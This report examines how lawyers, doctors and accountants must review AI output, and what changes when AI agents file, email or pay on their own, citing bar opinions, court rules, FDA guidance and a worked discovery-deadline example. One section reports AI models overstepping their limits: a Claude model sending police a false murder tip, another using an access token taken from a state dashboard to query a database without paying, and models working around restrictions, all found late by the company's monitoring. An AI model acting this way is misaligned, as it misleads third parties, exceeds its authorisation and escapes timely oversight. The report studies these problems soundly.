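# Professional duties to review AI output when AI systems can act on their own

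## What must a professional check before relying on AI output?

Lawyers, doctors, accountants and financial professionals have a duty to check what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces before they rely on it (the review duty). Much of this duty is older than AI. Lawyers, for example, have long been responsible for briefs that junior colleagues drafted. But AI systems produce a great deal of fluent text and confident advice, which can contain errors that readers don't notice. Since about 2023, courts, bar associations and health regulators have been working out how much checking is enough. A newer difficulty is that some AI systems can now file the document or send the money themselves.

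"Output" here means whatever an AI system produces for someone to read or use, such as a draft contract, a summary of a patient's record or a drug recommendation. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools such as email, court filing systems or payment accounts. A consequential action is a step, such as filing a lawsuit or prescribing a drug, that changes someone's legal, medical or financial position or is hard to undo. An agent may produce output and take a consequential action within the same minute, but regulators wrote most of their AI rules for output, assuming that a person would still have to act on it.

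### Conduct rules and ethics opinions

A profession's conduct rules are the standards its members must meet to keep their licences. For American lawyers, the highest court of each state generally adopts the rules, and a state bar or disciplinary office investigates complaints. Penalties range from a reprimand to loss of the licence. State medical boards and boards of accountancy do comparable work for doctors and accountants. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes model rules for lawyers, but these are not binding until a state adopts them.

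An ethics opinion, in which a committee explains how it interprets existing rules in a new situation, has less force than a rule. In Florida, rules are binding, the official comments printed under them are "aspirational", and ethics opinions are non-binding, according to *AI missteps in court filings prompt Florida Bar rules review* in Florida Bar News. When Florida's Supreme Court first addressed generative AI, in August 2024, it added warnings about the technology to the comments on four of its rules, as EDRM, an organisation for electronic-discovery specialists, describes in *Florida Takes a Measured Approach to Ethical Guardrails on Generative AI*.

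So a lawyer does not break a rule merely by departing from an ethics opinion. The opinions still matter, because lawyers take them into account when planning and state bars borrow their wording.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

American lawyers usually start from the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, which its ethics committee issued in July 2024. The opinion covers generative AI, software that produces text or other content on request. It does not bind lawyers, as Business Law Today points out in *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. The committee based the duty to review AI output on the duty of competence, which requires a lawyer to handle a client's work with adequate knowledge, skill and care. A lawyer who relies on AI output without an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach that duty.

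The committee set no fixed level of "appropriate" checking and let the amount vary with the tool and the task. Muchman (2024) explains in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* that reviewing documents calls for more checking than generating ideas. A lawyer who asks for possible arguments will weigh each one anyway, and a silly suggestion takes only a minute to reject. But if a tool summarises a contract and leaves out the termination clause, a lawyer who reads only the summary cannot find the error, however carefully they read.

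The committee said that a lawyer with many long contracts to summarise may not need to read them all if they have first tried the tool on a smaller batch and found its summaries accurate. It went further, saying that a tool designed for legal practice, or for a discrete task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or review", particularly where the lawyer's past experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. This second claim has drawn the most pointed criticism.

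Oliver Roberts, who teaches AI and legal practice at the law school of Washington University in St. Louis, argued in May 2026 that this is wrong. His National Law Review article, *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance*, describes a lawyer who likes a legal research tool and has never seen it invent a case. Under the ABA's wording, that lawyer is allowed to check less and may end up filing a fake citation. Roberts argues that past experience is a poor guide because vendors keep changing the models and safeguards underneath a familiar product. The committee called these tools "a rapidly moving target" elsewhere in the same opinion. Roberts also says the contract example leaves too much out, since the committee did not ask whether the test batch resembled the rest, how serious a missed clause would be, or whether the vendor had changed the tool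 between the test and the real job. The Mississippi Bar copied the disputed sentence word for word into its own Ethics Opinion 267, along with the advice to "trust but verify".

Roberts relies on a study that the ABA committee had also cited. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) evaluated AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal publishers, and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Hallucinating means stating something false or unsupported as if it were established. Legal research tools typically search a database of real cases, then have a language model write an answer from the results. This makes wholly invented cases rarer, but the model can still easily misread real ones. In one answer that LLRX quotes in *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, the LexisNexis tool presented a rule as good law and cited the case that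 had overruled it. The researchers ran their tests in 2024, before either publisher released its current generation of products, so the percentages don't measure the tools lawyers use now.

Two federal decisions from 2026 are better evidence that the problem continued after those versions. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit found three citations to real authorities with quotations that do not appear in them. The lawyer said a staff member had started the brief with Westlaw's CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters legal tool, according to EDRM's *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?*. In the other case, a single motion contained eight invented citations, which came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", as quoted in Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). The judge, Mark Kearney of the federal court in Philadelphia, punished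 two lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

Some evidence supports the ABA committee's instinct that a purpose-built tool deserves more trust. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) counts over four hundred court cases worldwide with AI-fabricated citations or statutes, and attributes the reported incidents largely to consumer chatbots rather than commercial legal platforms. This support is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with each kind of tool, so the count doesn't give an error rate for either. A benchmark by the testing company Vals AI also offers some support. Both legal and general AI systems matched or beat human lawyers on the accuracy of legal research, Legal Tech Monitor reported in *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). But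 a tool that is more accurate overall than the average lawyer can still occasionally invent a quotation, which is the kind of error that gets lawyers sanctioned.

A lawyer's own experience can fail to reveal the risk of false citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested a series of general-purpose models by having them produce legal documents and looking up every citation in two case-law databases. Newer models did not steadily improve. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, produced false citations at a rate of 6.57%, higher than a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models also put more citations into each document. If a tool errs at that rate and its errors are independent, a lawyer who looks up twenty of its citations has about a one in four chance of finding nothing wrong, and a brief with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one false one.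 These estimates are rough because errors probably cluster. Still, quite a lot of lawyers would check citations, find no errors, and wrongly conclude that the tool was safe. Lawyers who never check would see no errors at all until a judge or an opponent found one.

Roberts has the stronger argument on citations and quotations. Looking up a case is quick, an error is serious, and familiarity with the tool is weak evidence that it has not made one this time. But he goes too far in treating the whole passage as a mistake, because less checking is plainly fine for a list of ideas. His own proposal, that lawyers should verify "according to risk", also allows the amount of checking to vary. He and the committee disagree about what should determine that amount. The committee gave weight to how well the lawyer knows the tool, while Roberts would consider the consequences for the client if the output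 is wrong.

### What a signature certifies

Court filings are the one place where a binding rule, rather than a non-binding opinion, sets how much checking is required. A lawyer signs each filing, and the signature is a promise to the court. In federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a reasonable inquiry before signing. The signer then certifies, "to the best of the person's knowledge, information and belief", that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. Judges can punish a false certification, and they have applied the existing rule to filings that cite cases invented by AI.

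Courts are trying to prevent failures like the one in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Association* (2026). A Florida appeals court found that a lawyer had used generative AI throughout an appeal and had filed briefs full of false authority, mostly real cases cited for things they do not contain. The court counted at least 46 hallucinations, fined him and referred him to the state bar, as Law360 reported in *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

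By then, in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), Florida's Supreme Court had already decided that anyone who signs a court document also represents to the court that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on June 15, 2026. It covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, and the possible sanctions range from a reprimand to contempt and dismissal of the case. On the same day the court barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, which had come to vary from court to court.

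The court's commentary mentions AI, but the text of the amended rule does not. Florida signers also promise that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new item has no such qualifier. Read literally, it means that a signer who honestly believed a fake case was real has still made a false representation, and that good faith can matter only when the judge decides whether to impose a sanction and how severe it should be.

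The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) contains a model rule, in force from June 1, 2026, that individual courts may adopt. Under it, anyone who prepares a paper with AI must "carefully review" it and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material. The signature certifies both that the review took place and that the paper contains no such material. Florida's new promise concerns only the result. A lawyer there whose software checks every citation against a database, and gets them all right, has kept that promise without personally looking up any cases, though they must still have read the document. In a New York court that has adopted the model rule, the same lawyer would have to argue that running the software counts as carefully reviewing the paper.

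### The same check in medicine

American medical law contains a similar check, but lawmakers put it somewhere less obvious, in the definition of a medical device. Software that helps a doctor make decisions can count as a device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then regulates it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of this software, known as clinical decision support. To qualify, a program must meet four criteria:

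1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, whether about the patient or in general, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional (software that advises patients directly does not qualify).
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

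The fourth criterion is the medical counterpart of the lawyer's review duty, but it falls on the software maker, which must enable the doctor to check the output. The FDA set out its current reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), guidance that, like an ethics opinion, is not binding. The agency recommends that the maker state what the program is for and which inputs it needs, and explain in plain language how the underlying method works, what data it rests on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the program should show which relevant facts are missing or unexpected. The FDA also warns against information overload, since a doctor given forty pages of documentation with each suggestion is in practice no better able to review it.

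However well its maker documents it, a program meant for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion in the FDA's view, because the professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency adds that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without enough checking. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can fall outside device regulation, but one that uses the same information to predict trouble within the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA distinguishes in the same way between software that suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain and software that does so for acute back pain after an accident. Slides that two FDA officials presented in March also list an alarm for sepsis, a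 life-threatening reaction to infection, as regulated software (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*).

The FDA's 2022 guidance already excluded time-critical software under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute contains no such limit. According to the law firm Covington, the agency has now moved the limit to the fourth criterion and kept its overall approach, still without defining "time-critical". In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their working lives, and that the FDA supports its worry about automation bias with a single paper, published by an aerospace institute in 2004.

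Cooley is right that one old paper is weak evidence for a claim about how doctors behave, but the FDA's argument does not depend much on that claim. A doctor with two minutes cannot read a ten-minute explanation, regardless of their habits with automated advice or their experience with urgent decisions. The missing definition is the more serious problem, because a company whose product informs decisions over several hours or days has only the examples to guide it.

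A program that fails the test can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and the FDA can demand evidence about the product itself. So when a doctor has no time to check each recommendation, the FDA can check the software that makes them. No American agency approves legal research tools before lawyers use them, so more depends on the lawyer's own review.

The 2026 guidance is looser than its predecessor in one respect. The FDA previously expected a program to offer a list of options, but now says it will not enforce device requirements against one that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Several of the guidance's examples of acceptable software, including one that drafts a treatment plan for patients with cognitive impairment, describe output that is to be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a professional. Covington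 notes that the FDA did not address how the criteria apply to generative AI products, and lists AI-generated prescription renewals among the open cases.

A lawyer with a draft brief and a doctor with a suggested treatment plan are in much the same position. The AI system produces something, the professional checks it, and then the professional acts. Accountants and tax preparers work in a similar order under their own rules. This order gives some protection even when the checking is poor, because an invented case or a wrong dose does no harm until someone signs the brief or writes the prescription, which leaves time to catch the mistake.

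## What changes when the AI system takes the action itself?

An AI agent that can send the brief or pay the invoice itself removes the gap between finishing the work and acting on it. Other things are lost with that gap, as an invented case shows. A supplier has sued a company over a contract, and the company's law firm has a discovery deadline on Friday. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over documents and answers questions at the other side's request. The supplier has asked for two years of emails. Normally, a junior lawyer would draft the written responses, a paralegal would collect the emails, and a partner would sign the responses and send everything to the supplier's lawyers on Friday afternoon.

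### What the human act did

Waiting for the partner's signature forces a pause, even though the step looks like a formality. While the package waits, the junior lawyer may remember a mailbox that nobody searched. Signing also gives one person a reason to look at the whole package. The junior lawyer knows the responses and the paralegal knows the emails, but the partner is the one likely to notice that the responses promise documents the paralegal left out.

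A court can also attribute a signature to a particular person. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires someone to sign discovery responses and thereby certify that they made a reasonable inquiry, much as Rule 11 does for court filings. If the responses are misleading, the judge knows whom to question. Until the partner sends them, any mistake stays inside the office and might take an hour to fix.

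None of this guaranteed care. The lawyer in *Capital Standard* filed his own briefs, and the false citations still reached the court.

### One deadline, eight steps

Now suppose the partner tells an AI agent to "deal with" the discovery deadline. The agent can use the firm's email, calendar, document store, court filing account and billing software. It might take the eight steps below.

| Step | What the agent does | Does it leave the firm? | Can the firm undo it? | Does a duty to check output cover it? |
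|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Finds the supplier's request and the client's instructions | No, apart from any outside company that hosts the AI system | There is nothing to undo, though the agent can miss a message | No, unless the agent writes a summary |
| Searching outside databases | Looks up people named in the emails | Yes, the database provider receives the search terms | No | Only the results, if a lawyer relies on them |
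| Asking for more time | Emails the supplier's lawyer to request two extra weeks | Yes | No, since the other side has read the request even if the firm withdraws it | In theory, but the email has gone before anyone reads it |
| Changing the calendar | Moves the deadline to the new date | No | Yes, if someone notices before Friday | Probably not |
| Drafting | Writes the responses and picks the emails to hand over | No | Yes | Yes |
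| Serving | Sends the responses and emails to the supplier's lawyers | Yes | Partly: the firm can correct a response or ask for an email back | Yes, but the check is useful only if someone stops the agent first |
| Filing | Files a notice with the court that the firm has responded | Yes | Partly: a correction usually leaves the original on the record | Yes, but again only a check beforehand prevents the error |
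| Billing | Records the time and sends the client an invoice | Yes | Mostly, by a corrected invoice or a refund | Doubtful, though separate rules on fees apply |

The review duty fits drafting well because a lawyer can read the draft before relying on it. It works for serving and filing only if somebody has arranged for the agent to stop for review before it acts. Most of the other steps either produce nothing to read or leave no time for reading.

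The request for more time and the calendar change are the most dangerous pair of actions. Suppose the agent writes to the supplier's lawyer on Wednesday, and the lawyer answers that two weeks should be fine but the client has to confirm. The agent treats this as a yes and moves the deadline. On Monday the supplier refuses. By then the firm has missed the real deadline and may have lost its right to object to parts of the supplier's request. The firm's responses could still be flawless, and a partner who later read every word of them would satisfy a duty to check output but would learn about the missed deadline from the other side.

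Other duties partly address this problem. Confidentiality rules limit what the agent may type into an outside database, and a lawyer who misses a deadline has probably breached the duty of diligence, even if the agent moved the calendar entry. But the duty of diligence doesn't specify when the lawyer should check the agent's work. Lawyers disagree about whether to check each step or only the finished product, and in this case it is hard to say what the finished product is. It could be the responses or the notice to the court, but the client's goal was for the firm to meet the deadline.

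### How the old protections weaken

A person who writes a difficult email can save it as a draft and reread it later before sending it. An AI agent typically sends an email with a single command that contains the text, so nobody may be able to read the text until the moment it leaves the firm. The firm can restore the pause by requiring approval before action, which means that a person must agree to a particular action before the system can carry it out. Deciding which actions need approval is harder than it looks.

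Nobody has an obvious reason to review the whole task, either, because the agent has split it into pieces that each seem too small for a partner's attention. Professionals also tend to sort AI tasks by how important they sound. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) summarises a 2024 survey in which more than 95% of respondents said it would be ethical to trust AI with basic administrative tasks, while fewer than 10% would feel comfortable letting it represent clients in court or make final decisions on complex matters. Most lawyers would probably call the calendar change administrative, yet it could harm the client more than a badly worded response.

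The agent files through the partner's account, so the court record attributes the document to the partner, who may never have opened it. A log can list every command to the second, which makes it better evidence than anyone's memory of a busy week. But in this case the log would not show that any person decided to ask for two more weeks.

Joe Stephens, a public defender who also teaches law at Texas Tech, raises a related question in Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability* (2026). Discussing an ABA task force report, he asks whether fault for an AI mistake lies with the developer, the data provider or "the lawyer who approved the work". Here, the lawyer approved the email to opposing counsel only by telling the agent to deal with the deadline.

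Two of the first three steps have effects outside the firm before a draft exists, so a mistake in either can leave the office before the work is finished. The search may reveal to a database company which employees the firm is worried about, and the supplier learns from the email that the firm is not ready. If a partner waits to review the completed responses, it will be too late to prevent either disclosure.

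The agent's speed makes all of this worse. With fifty such deadlines a week, the agent might finish its part of the work in an afternoon, but the firm would have four hundred steps to review. At two minutes each, that would take more than thirteen hours. The actual time would be longer, because a single row of the table, such as reading email, can involve dozens of separate commands.

The same problem arises outside law. The FDA's fourth criterion assumes that a doctor will have a recommendation to review, but there may be none if software orders a drug itself. If an agent pays a false invoice, an accountant who checks the books at the end of the month will find the error weeks after the money has left the account.

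### A false tip to the police

A well-documented case of an agent's action not being noticed promptly comes from an AI company's testing rather than professional practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by the company's Claude models, including "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have".

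On July 18, 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information, and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

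The Claude model's instructions banned several kinds of action, including logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Whoever wrote the list tried to anticipate harmful actions but missed an ordinary one. An instruction to "deal with" a deadline leaves far more actions open than that list did.

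Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the Philadelphia police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ by a day). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until then, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). They then found that it had been marked as spam in the site's records and had never reached investigators. The spam filter was the only reason the false tip did little harm, and a law firm cannot count on the opposing lawyer's filter to stop a false message from its AI system.

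In a separate case, a Claude model should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website, but it submitted them. The older professional rules left a similar step to a person.

Another disclosed incident looks more like everyday professional research. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, a model called Claude Mythos 5 took an access token, a kind of digital key, from a state agency's public dashboard. It used the token to query the agency's database without paying the fee, Bot Mutiny reports. If the law firm's agent did something similar while searching outside databases, the resulting memo could be accurate and well cited, and a lawyer checking it would find no sign of how the agent got the data. Anthropic says most of the behaviours it found are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given.

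The search for these incidents also shows how far the volume of agent activity can exceed what people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier stage of the work, when the company looked for models that had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did, for signs of internet access, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A person reading one of those each minute would need about 77 years of full-time work. An initial, narrower search, also carried out by AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts, including one that recorded a January incident that Anthropic did not find until August at the earliest.

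These cases do not show how often a law firm's agent would misbehave. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic published neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. A firm would not normally let an agent browse random web pages, and a missed court date would probably be noticed sooner than an anonymous tip. But Anthropic had unusually good records and staff whose job was to study its models, both of which most professional offices lack, and it still took more than two months to notice. The company has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. A firm that bought an agent to send emails and file documents does not have that option.

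### What agents already do in professional work

Some professional organisations already use AI agents, but a survey suggests they are a minority. Thomson Reuters surveyed more than 1,500 people in law, tax and accounting, corporate risk and government, across more than two dozen countries. Fifteen percent said their organisation uses agentic AI tools, compared with 40% for generative AI. Agentic AI use was between 14% and 18% in each of law firms, tax firms, and corporate legal and tax departments. Another 53% of respondents said their organisation was planning to use agentic AI or considering it.

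The 15% figure probably overstates how many organisations let agents take consequential actions. The survey's example of agentic AI was a system that researches the law, drafts a document, identifies pitfalls and revises the draft without step-by-step guidance. Such a system can still give its draft to a person at the end, in which case the ordinary review duty works fairly well. The most common uses were workflow automation, research, writing, data analysis and risk assessment. Of these, workflow automation is the most likely to include sending or filing something. Some respondents also confused agentic AI with generative AI when they explained their views.

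One American law-firm attorney in the survey liked prompting a tool and reviewing the result, but objected to a machine "potentially acting on my behalf without that very concrete review".

A Thomson Reuters marketing page describes the survey's finding more boldly, saying that "15% of elite firms" have moved on to "Autonomous Agents". The survey did not sample elite firms. Its respondents included government bodies and corporate departments, and 45% of those in the legal part came from firms with ten lawyers or fewer, according to NY Daily Record (2026). Thomson Reuters also sells AI tools to the professions it surveys, which is a reason to rely on its published percentages rather than its marketing.

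General AI use is much more common among lawyers. In Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 70% of law-firm attorneys reported using AI at least once a week. That figure mostly shows how many lawyers have AI output to check, and it isn't evidence that agents are filing their papers.

The best figures for accounting come from the tax and accounting professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey who already use generative AI. Of these, 53% use it to prepare tax returns, and the same share use it for accounting or bookkeeping. These categories don't distinguish a tool that suggests a ledger entry from one that posts it, or a tool that fills in a return from one that submits it. The survey did not cover medicine, and nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for doctors. The main documented case in medicine is Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals.

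All of these percentages are somewhat old. Thomson Reuters had published its survey by mid-February 2026, before most of the year's new models appeared, and more than half of its respondents worked for organisations that were then planning or considering the use of agents. The share using them in December is probably higher, but no survey has yet counted how many of those agents can file, prescribe or pay without a person's approval.

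## Which actions do lawyers' regulators let an AI agent take?

In 2026, bar organisations in California, Alabama, New York and Florida published or drafted advice that specifically addresses AI agents. The firmest limits cover work most people would recognise as a lawyer's. In California, an agent must not file documents or communicate with a court on its own. Florida's draft would stop agents from negotiating claims or taking depositions, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before trial. The advice is much vaguer about calendars and routine emails, which caused the missed deadline in the discovery example.

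### How much force the texts have

Only one of the texts, California's Senate Bill 574 (SB 574), is binding law. It covers the use of generative AI by lawyers and arbitrators, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a web page that reproduces the enacted text, notes that most California bills take effect on the following January 1 unless they are urgent or set their own date. SB 574 passed by an ordinary majority and its title does not declare urgency, so its rules for lawyers most likely apply from January 1, 2027. The law firm Reed Smith, describing an earlier version in *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys* (2026), wrote that the bill created no separate penalties and that judges would enforce it through court sanctions and the state bar through discipline.

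The rest of California's work on agents began in August 2025, when the state's Supreme Court sent a letter to the State Bar of California, which licenses and disciplines lawyers. The court told the bar to consider moving its 2023 advice on generative AI into the official comments on the conduct rules, and asked it to consider adding advice on agents. The bar's ethics committee responded by rewriting the advice as the *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the bar's trustees approved in May. The guidance explains how the committee thinks existing duties apply to AI, and it doesn't amend any rule.

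The committee also drafted new comments on six rules, including those on competence, confidentiality and supervision. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, told the trustees that the drafts would not alter the text of the rules and that the Supreme Court would have to adopt any change. The committee revised the drafts in June, and a second round of public comment closed on August 6, according to the bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

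The other states' documents are advisory. Alabama's ethics opinion, Formal Opinion 2026-01, published as the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), names agentic AI alongside generative AI. Its central position is that AI creates no new duties for lawyers. Existing duties, such as competence and supervision, apply to every Alabama lawyer who uses AI on client matters. The opinion makes clear who is responsible, but it is too general to settle whether an agent may email the other side.

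The New York State Bar Association is a voluntary association that does not license or discipline anyone. Its House of Delegates approved the *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on October 31. The guidelines do not amend New York's conduct rules (Captain Compliance, *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, 2026). One of the association's stated aims is to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands" (quoted in Katz, *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, 2026).

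Guideline 9E in the New York document is titled "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". The drafters placed it with the guidelines on supervision, directly after one on nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems, and covered court submissions elsewhere. The title and placement suggest they were considering what a lawyer has authorised a system to do, as well as what it has written. But a title is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which actions need a person's approval.

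Florida's text is still a proposal. Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* that a Florida Bar committee was due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026, and that the bar's board would likely hold a final vote in the spring. Even if approved, the text would only be advisory, like the Florida Bar's (2024) Opinion 24-1 on generative AI.

### What an agent may do

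The table compares California's guidance, SB 574 and Florida's proposal. "Alone" means no person approves the particular action before the agent takes it. "Probably" means the answer is inferred from general wording that does not mention the action.

| Action | California's guidance | SB 574 | Florida's proposed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing a document | Not alone: a lawyer must review and approve it first | A lawyer must personally verify the citations and disclose the use of AI to the court | Never, if it calls for the lawyer's own judgment |
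| Speaking to a court | Not alone | Probably not alone | Never, if it calls for the lawyer's own judgment |
| Advising a client | Only with meaningful supervision and review by a lawyer | Probably not alone | Never, if it calls for the lawyer's own judgment |
| Negotiating | Probably only with meaningful supervision and review | Probably not alone | Never, for claims |
| Taking a deposition | Probably only with meaningful supervision and review | Probably not alone | Never |
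| Scheduling | No specific limit on the action, but lawyers must limit the agent's access to calendars and email | Probably allowed | Open, with a warning that each part of the task has its own risks |
| Sending client data | Not without safeguards and human review | Only into AI systems with restricted access; no specific limit on what an agent then sends out | Opinion 24-1 already requires lawyers to research how a program keeps and shares data |

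Most of California's limits are conditions. An agent can prepare a court paper, and perhaps submit it, as long as a lawyer has reviewed and approved it. Florida's draft bars agents from depositions and from negotiating claims, even with a lawyer's approval. Opinion 24-1 already prevented lawyers from handing the negotiation of claims to generative AI, along with anything else that needs their "personal judgment and participation", according to JD Supra.

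Florida's outright ban on negotiation by AI agents leaves some room for argument about what counts as negotiation. Suppose a lawyer decides to offer $40,000 to settle a claim, approves the wording of the email and tells the agent to send it at nine the next morning. The lawyer made every choice in that offer, so it seems wrong to say the agent negotiated. If the agent may also answer a counter-offer anywhere below $50,000, it is choosing how quickly to concede and what to reveal. The ban makes more sense for this second arrangement, even though a lawyer approved the upper limit in advance.

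Following California's guidance would have prevented the first mistake in the discovery example, where the agent emailed the supplier's lawyer to ask for two extra weeks. The committee tells lawyers not to let an agent send client information outside the firm, including in "automated communications", without appropriate safeguards and human review. The email contained such information because it revealed that the client was not ready. An agent that bargains with the other side over a deadline is also acting for the client, and the committee wants "meaningful lawyer supervision" when a system acts in a representative capacity. The answer is less certain in Florida, because asking for time is not negotiating a claim, but deciding whether to admit that a client needs more time may well call for a lawyer's judgment.

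No text deals as clearly with the second mistake, in which the agent moved the deadline in the firm's own calendar. The closest is California's instruction to limit an agent's access to internal systems, including email and calendars. The committee's stated reason is confidentiality, but the same limit could have prevented this mistake, because an agent that could read the calendar but not edit it would have had to ask someone to enter the new date.

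Florida's drafters noticed that scheduling is less simple than it sounds. In their example, a lawyer gives an agent broad access and tells it to manage a calendar. The agent then directs other agents to read emails, record and transcribe meetings, notify the people invited and write agendas. The lawyer has therefore delegated the recording of client conversations without realizing it. The draft recommends telling clients when an agent is recording and when they are communicating with an AI program.

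Under California's SB 574, no paper filed in court may contain a citation that a lawyer responsible for the paper "has not personally verified", so lawyers can't leave the verification to an AI agent, however reliable it is. An earlier version of the bill would also have required lawyers to read the cited authorities, according to *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* (Morris, 2026), but the final text requires only the verification.

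The duty covers only part of the discovery example. The legislature put it in a section of California's procedural code that does not apply to discovery requests or responses, which normally go to the other side rather than to the court. If the supplier had sued in a California state court, a lawyer would have to verify any citation in the notice the agent filed, but this duty would not apply to the responses the agent served. For those, the lawyer would still have SB 574's general duty to take "reasonable steps" to verify what the AI system produced.

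### Delegating the practice of law

The most disputed sentence in SB 574 is "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence." The section on lawyers does not mention agents, but its definition of generative AI covers any system that can generate synthetic content such as text. An agent built on a language model is therefore covered even when it is doing something else, such as moving a calendar entry. The section does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law".

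Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (August 2026) gives the sentence its strictest reading. It takes "the practice of law" to include tasks such as communicating with clients, drafting advice and finding the right form to file, and concludes that lawyers could not give any of them to generative AI. On this reading, the sentence is "a hard prohibition", so supervising the AI would not make the delegation lawful. Lawyers could delegate only clerical tasks, which courts have sometimes defined more narrowly than modern firms do when assigning work to staff.

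The Governor of California's press release, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the law more mildly. It says the law stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" to AI, and gives briefs and legal judgment as examples. The statute does not contain "fully" or "core", and the press release does not bind judges.

The statute itself gives better reasons for the milder reading. Immediately after the ban, it sets out what a lawyer must do when using generative AI "to assist in the practice of law", including verifying case citations and correcting invented material. Those duties would have little purpose if a lawyer could not use AI for research or drafting. The legislature also told arbitrators, the private decision-makers who settle some disputes outside court, not to delegate "any part" of their decision-making, but left those words out of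 the sentence about lawyers. So a lawyer who has an agent draft a brief, then checks and rewrites it, is probably getting the kind of assistance the statute allows.

The strict reading is more plausible for an agent that acts alone. If the agent tells a client to reject a settlement and nobody sees the message first, no lawyer has used it as an assistant. The lawyer may have given instructions for the general situation, but did not weigh this offer for this client. Artificial Lawyer may therefore be right about some agents, even if it is wrong about most drafting tools.

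A definition of delegation would help. In August, before the bill passed, Jonathan Morris, a lawyer at Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, proposed one for the conduct rules in comments to the state bar. Under his definition, using technology would not count as delegation if the lawyer keeps independent judgment over important legal decisions and approves important work and actions "before they are used or taken". This wording would fit SB 574 well, but a comment on a conduct rule could not bind a court interpreting the statute.

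### A tension in California's guidance

In its passage on competence, California's committee writes that lawyers "remain responsible for reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". It adds that the more autonomy a system has, the more a lawyer must do to set up "oversight mechanisms" that keep professional judgment with the lawyer. These duties are hard to meet together, because an agent has hardly any autonomy left to oversee if a lawyer approves every decision it makes.

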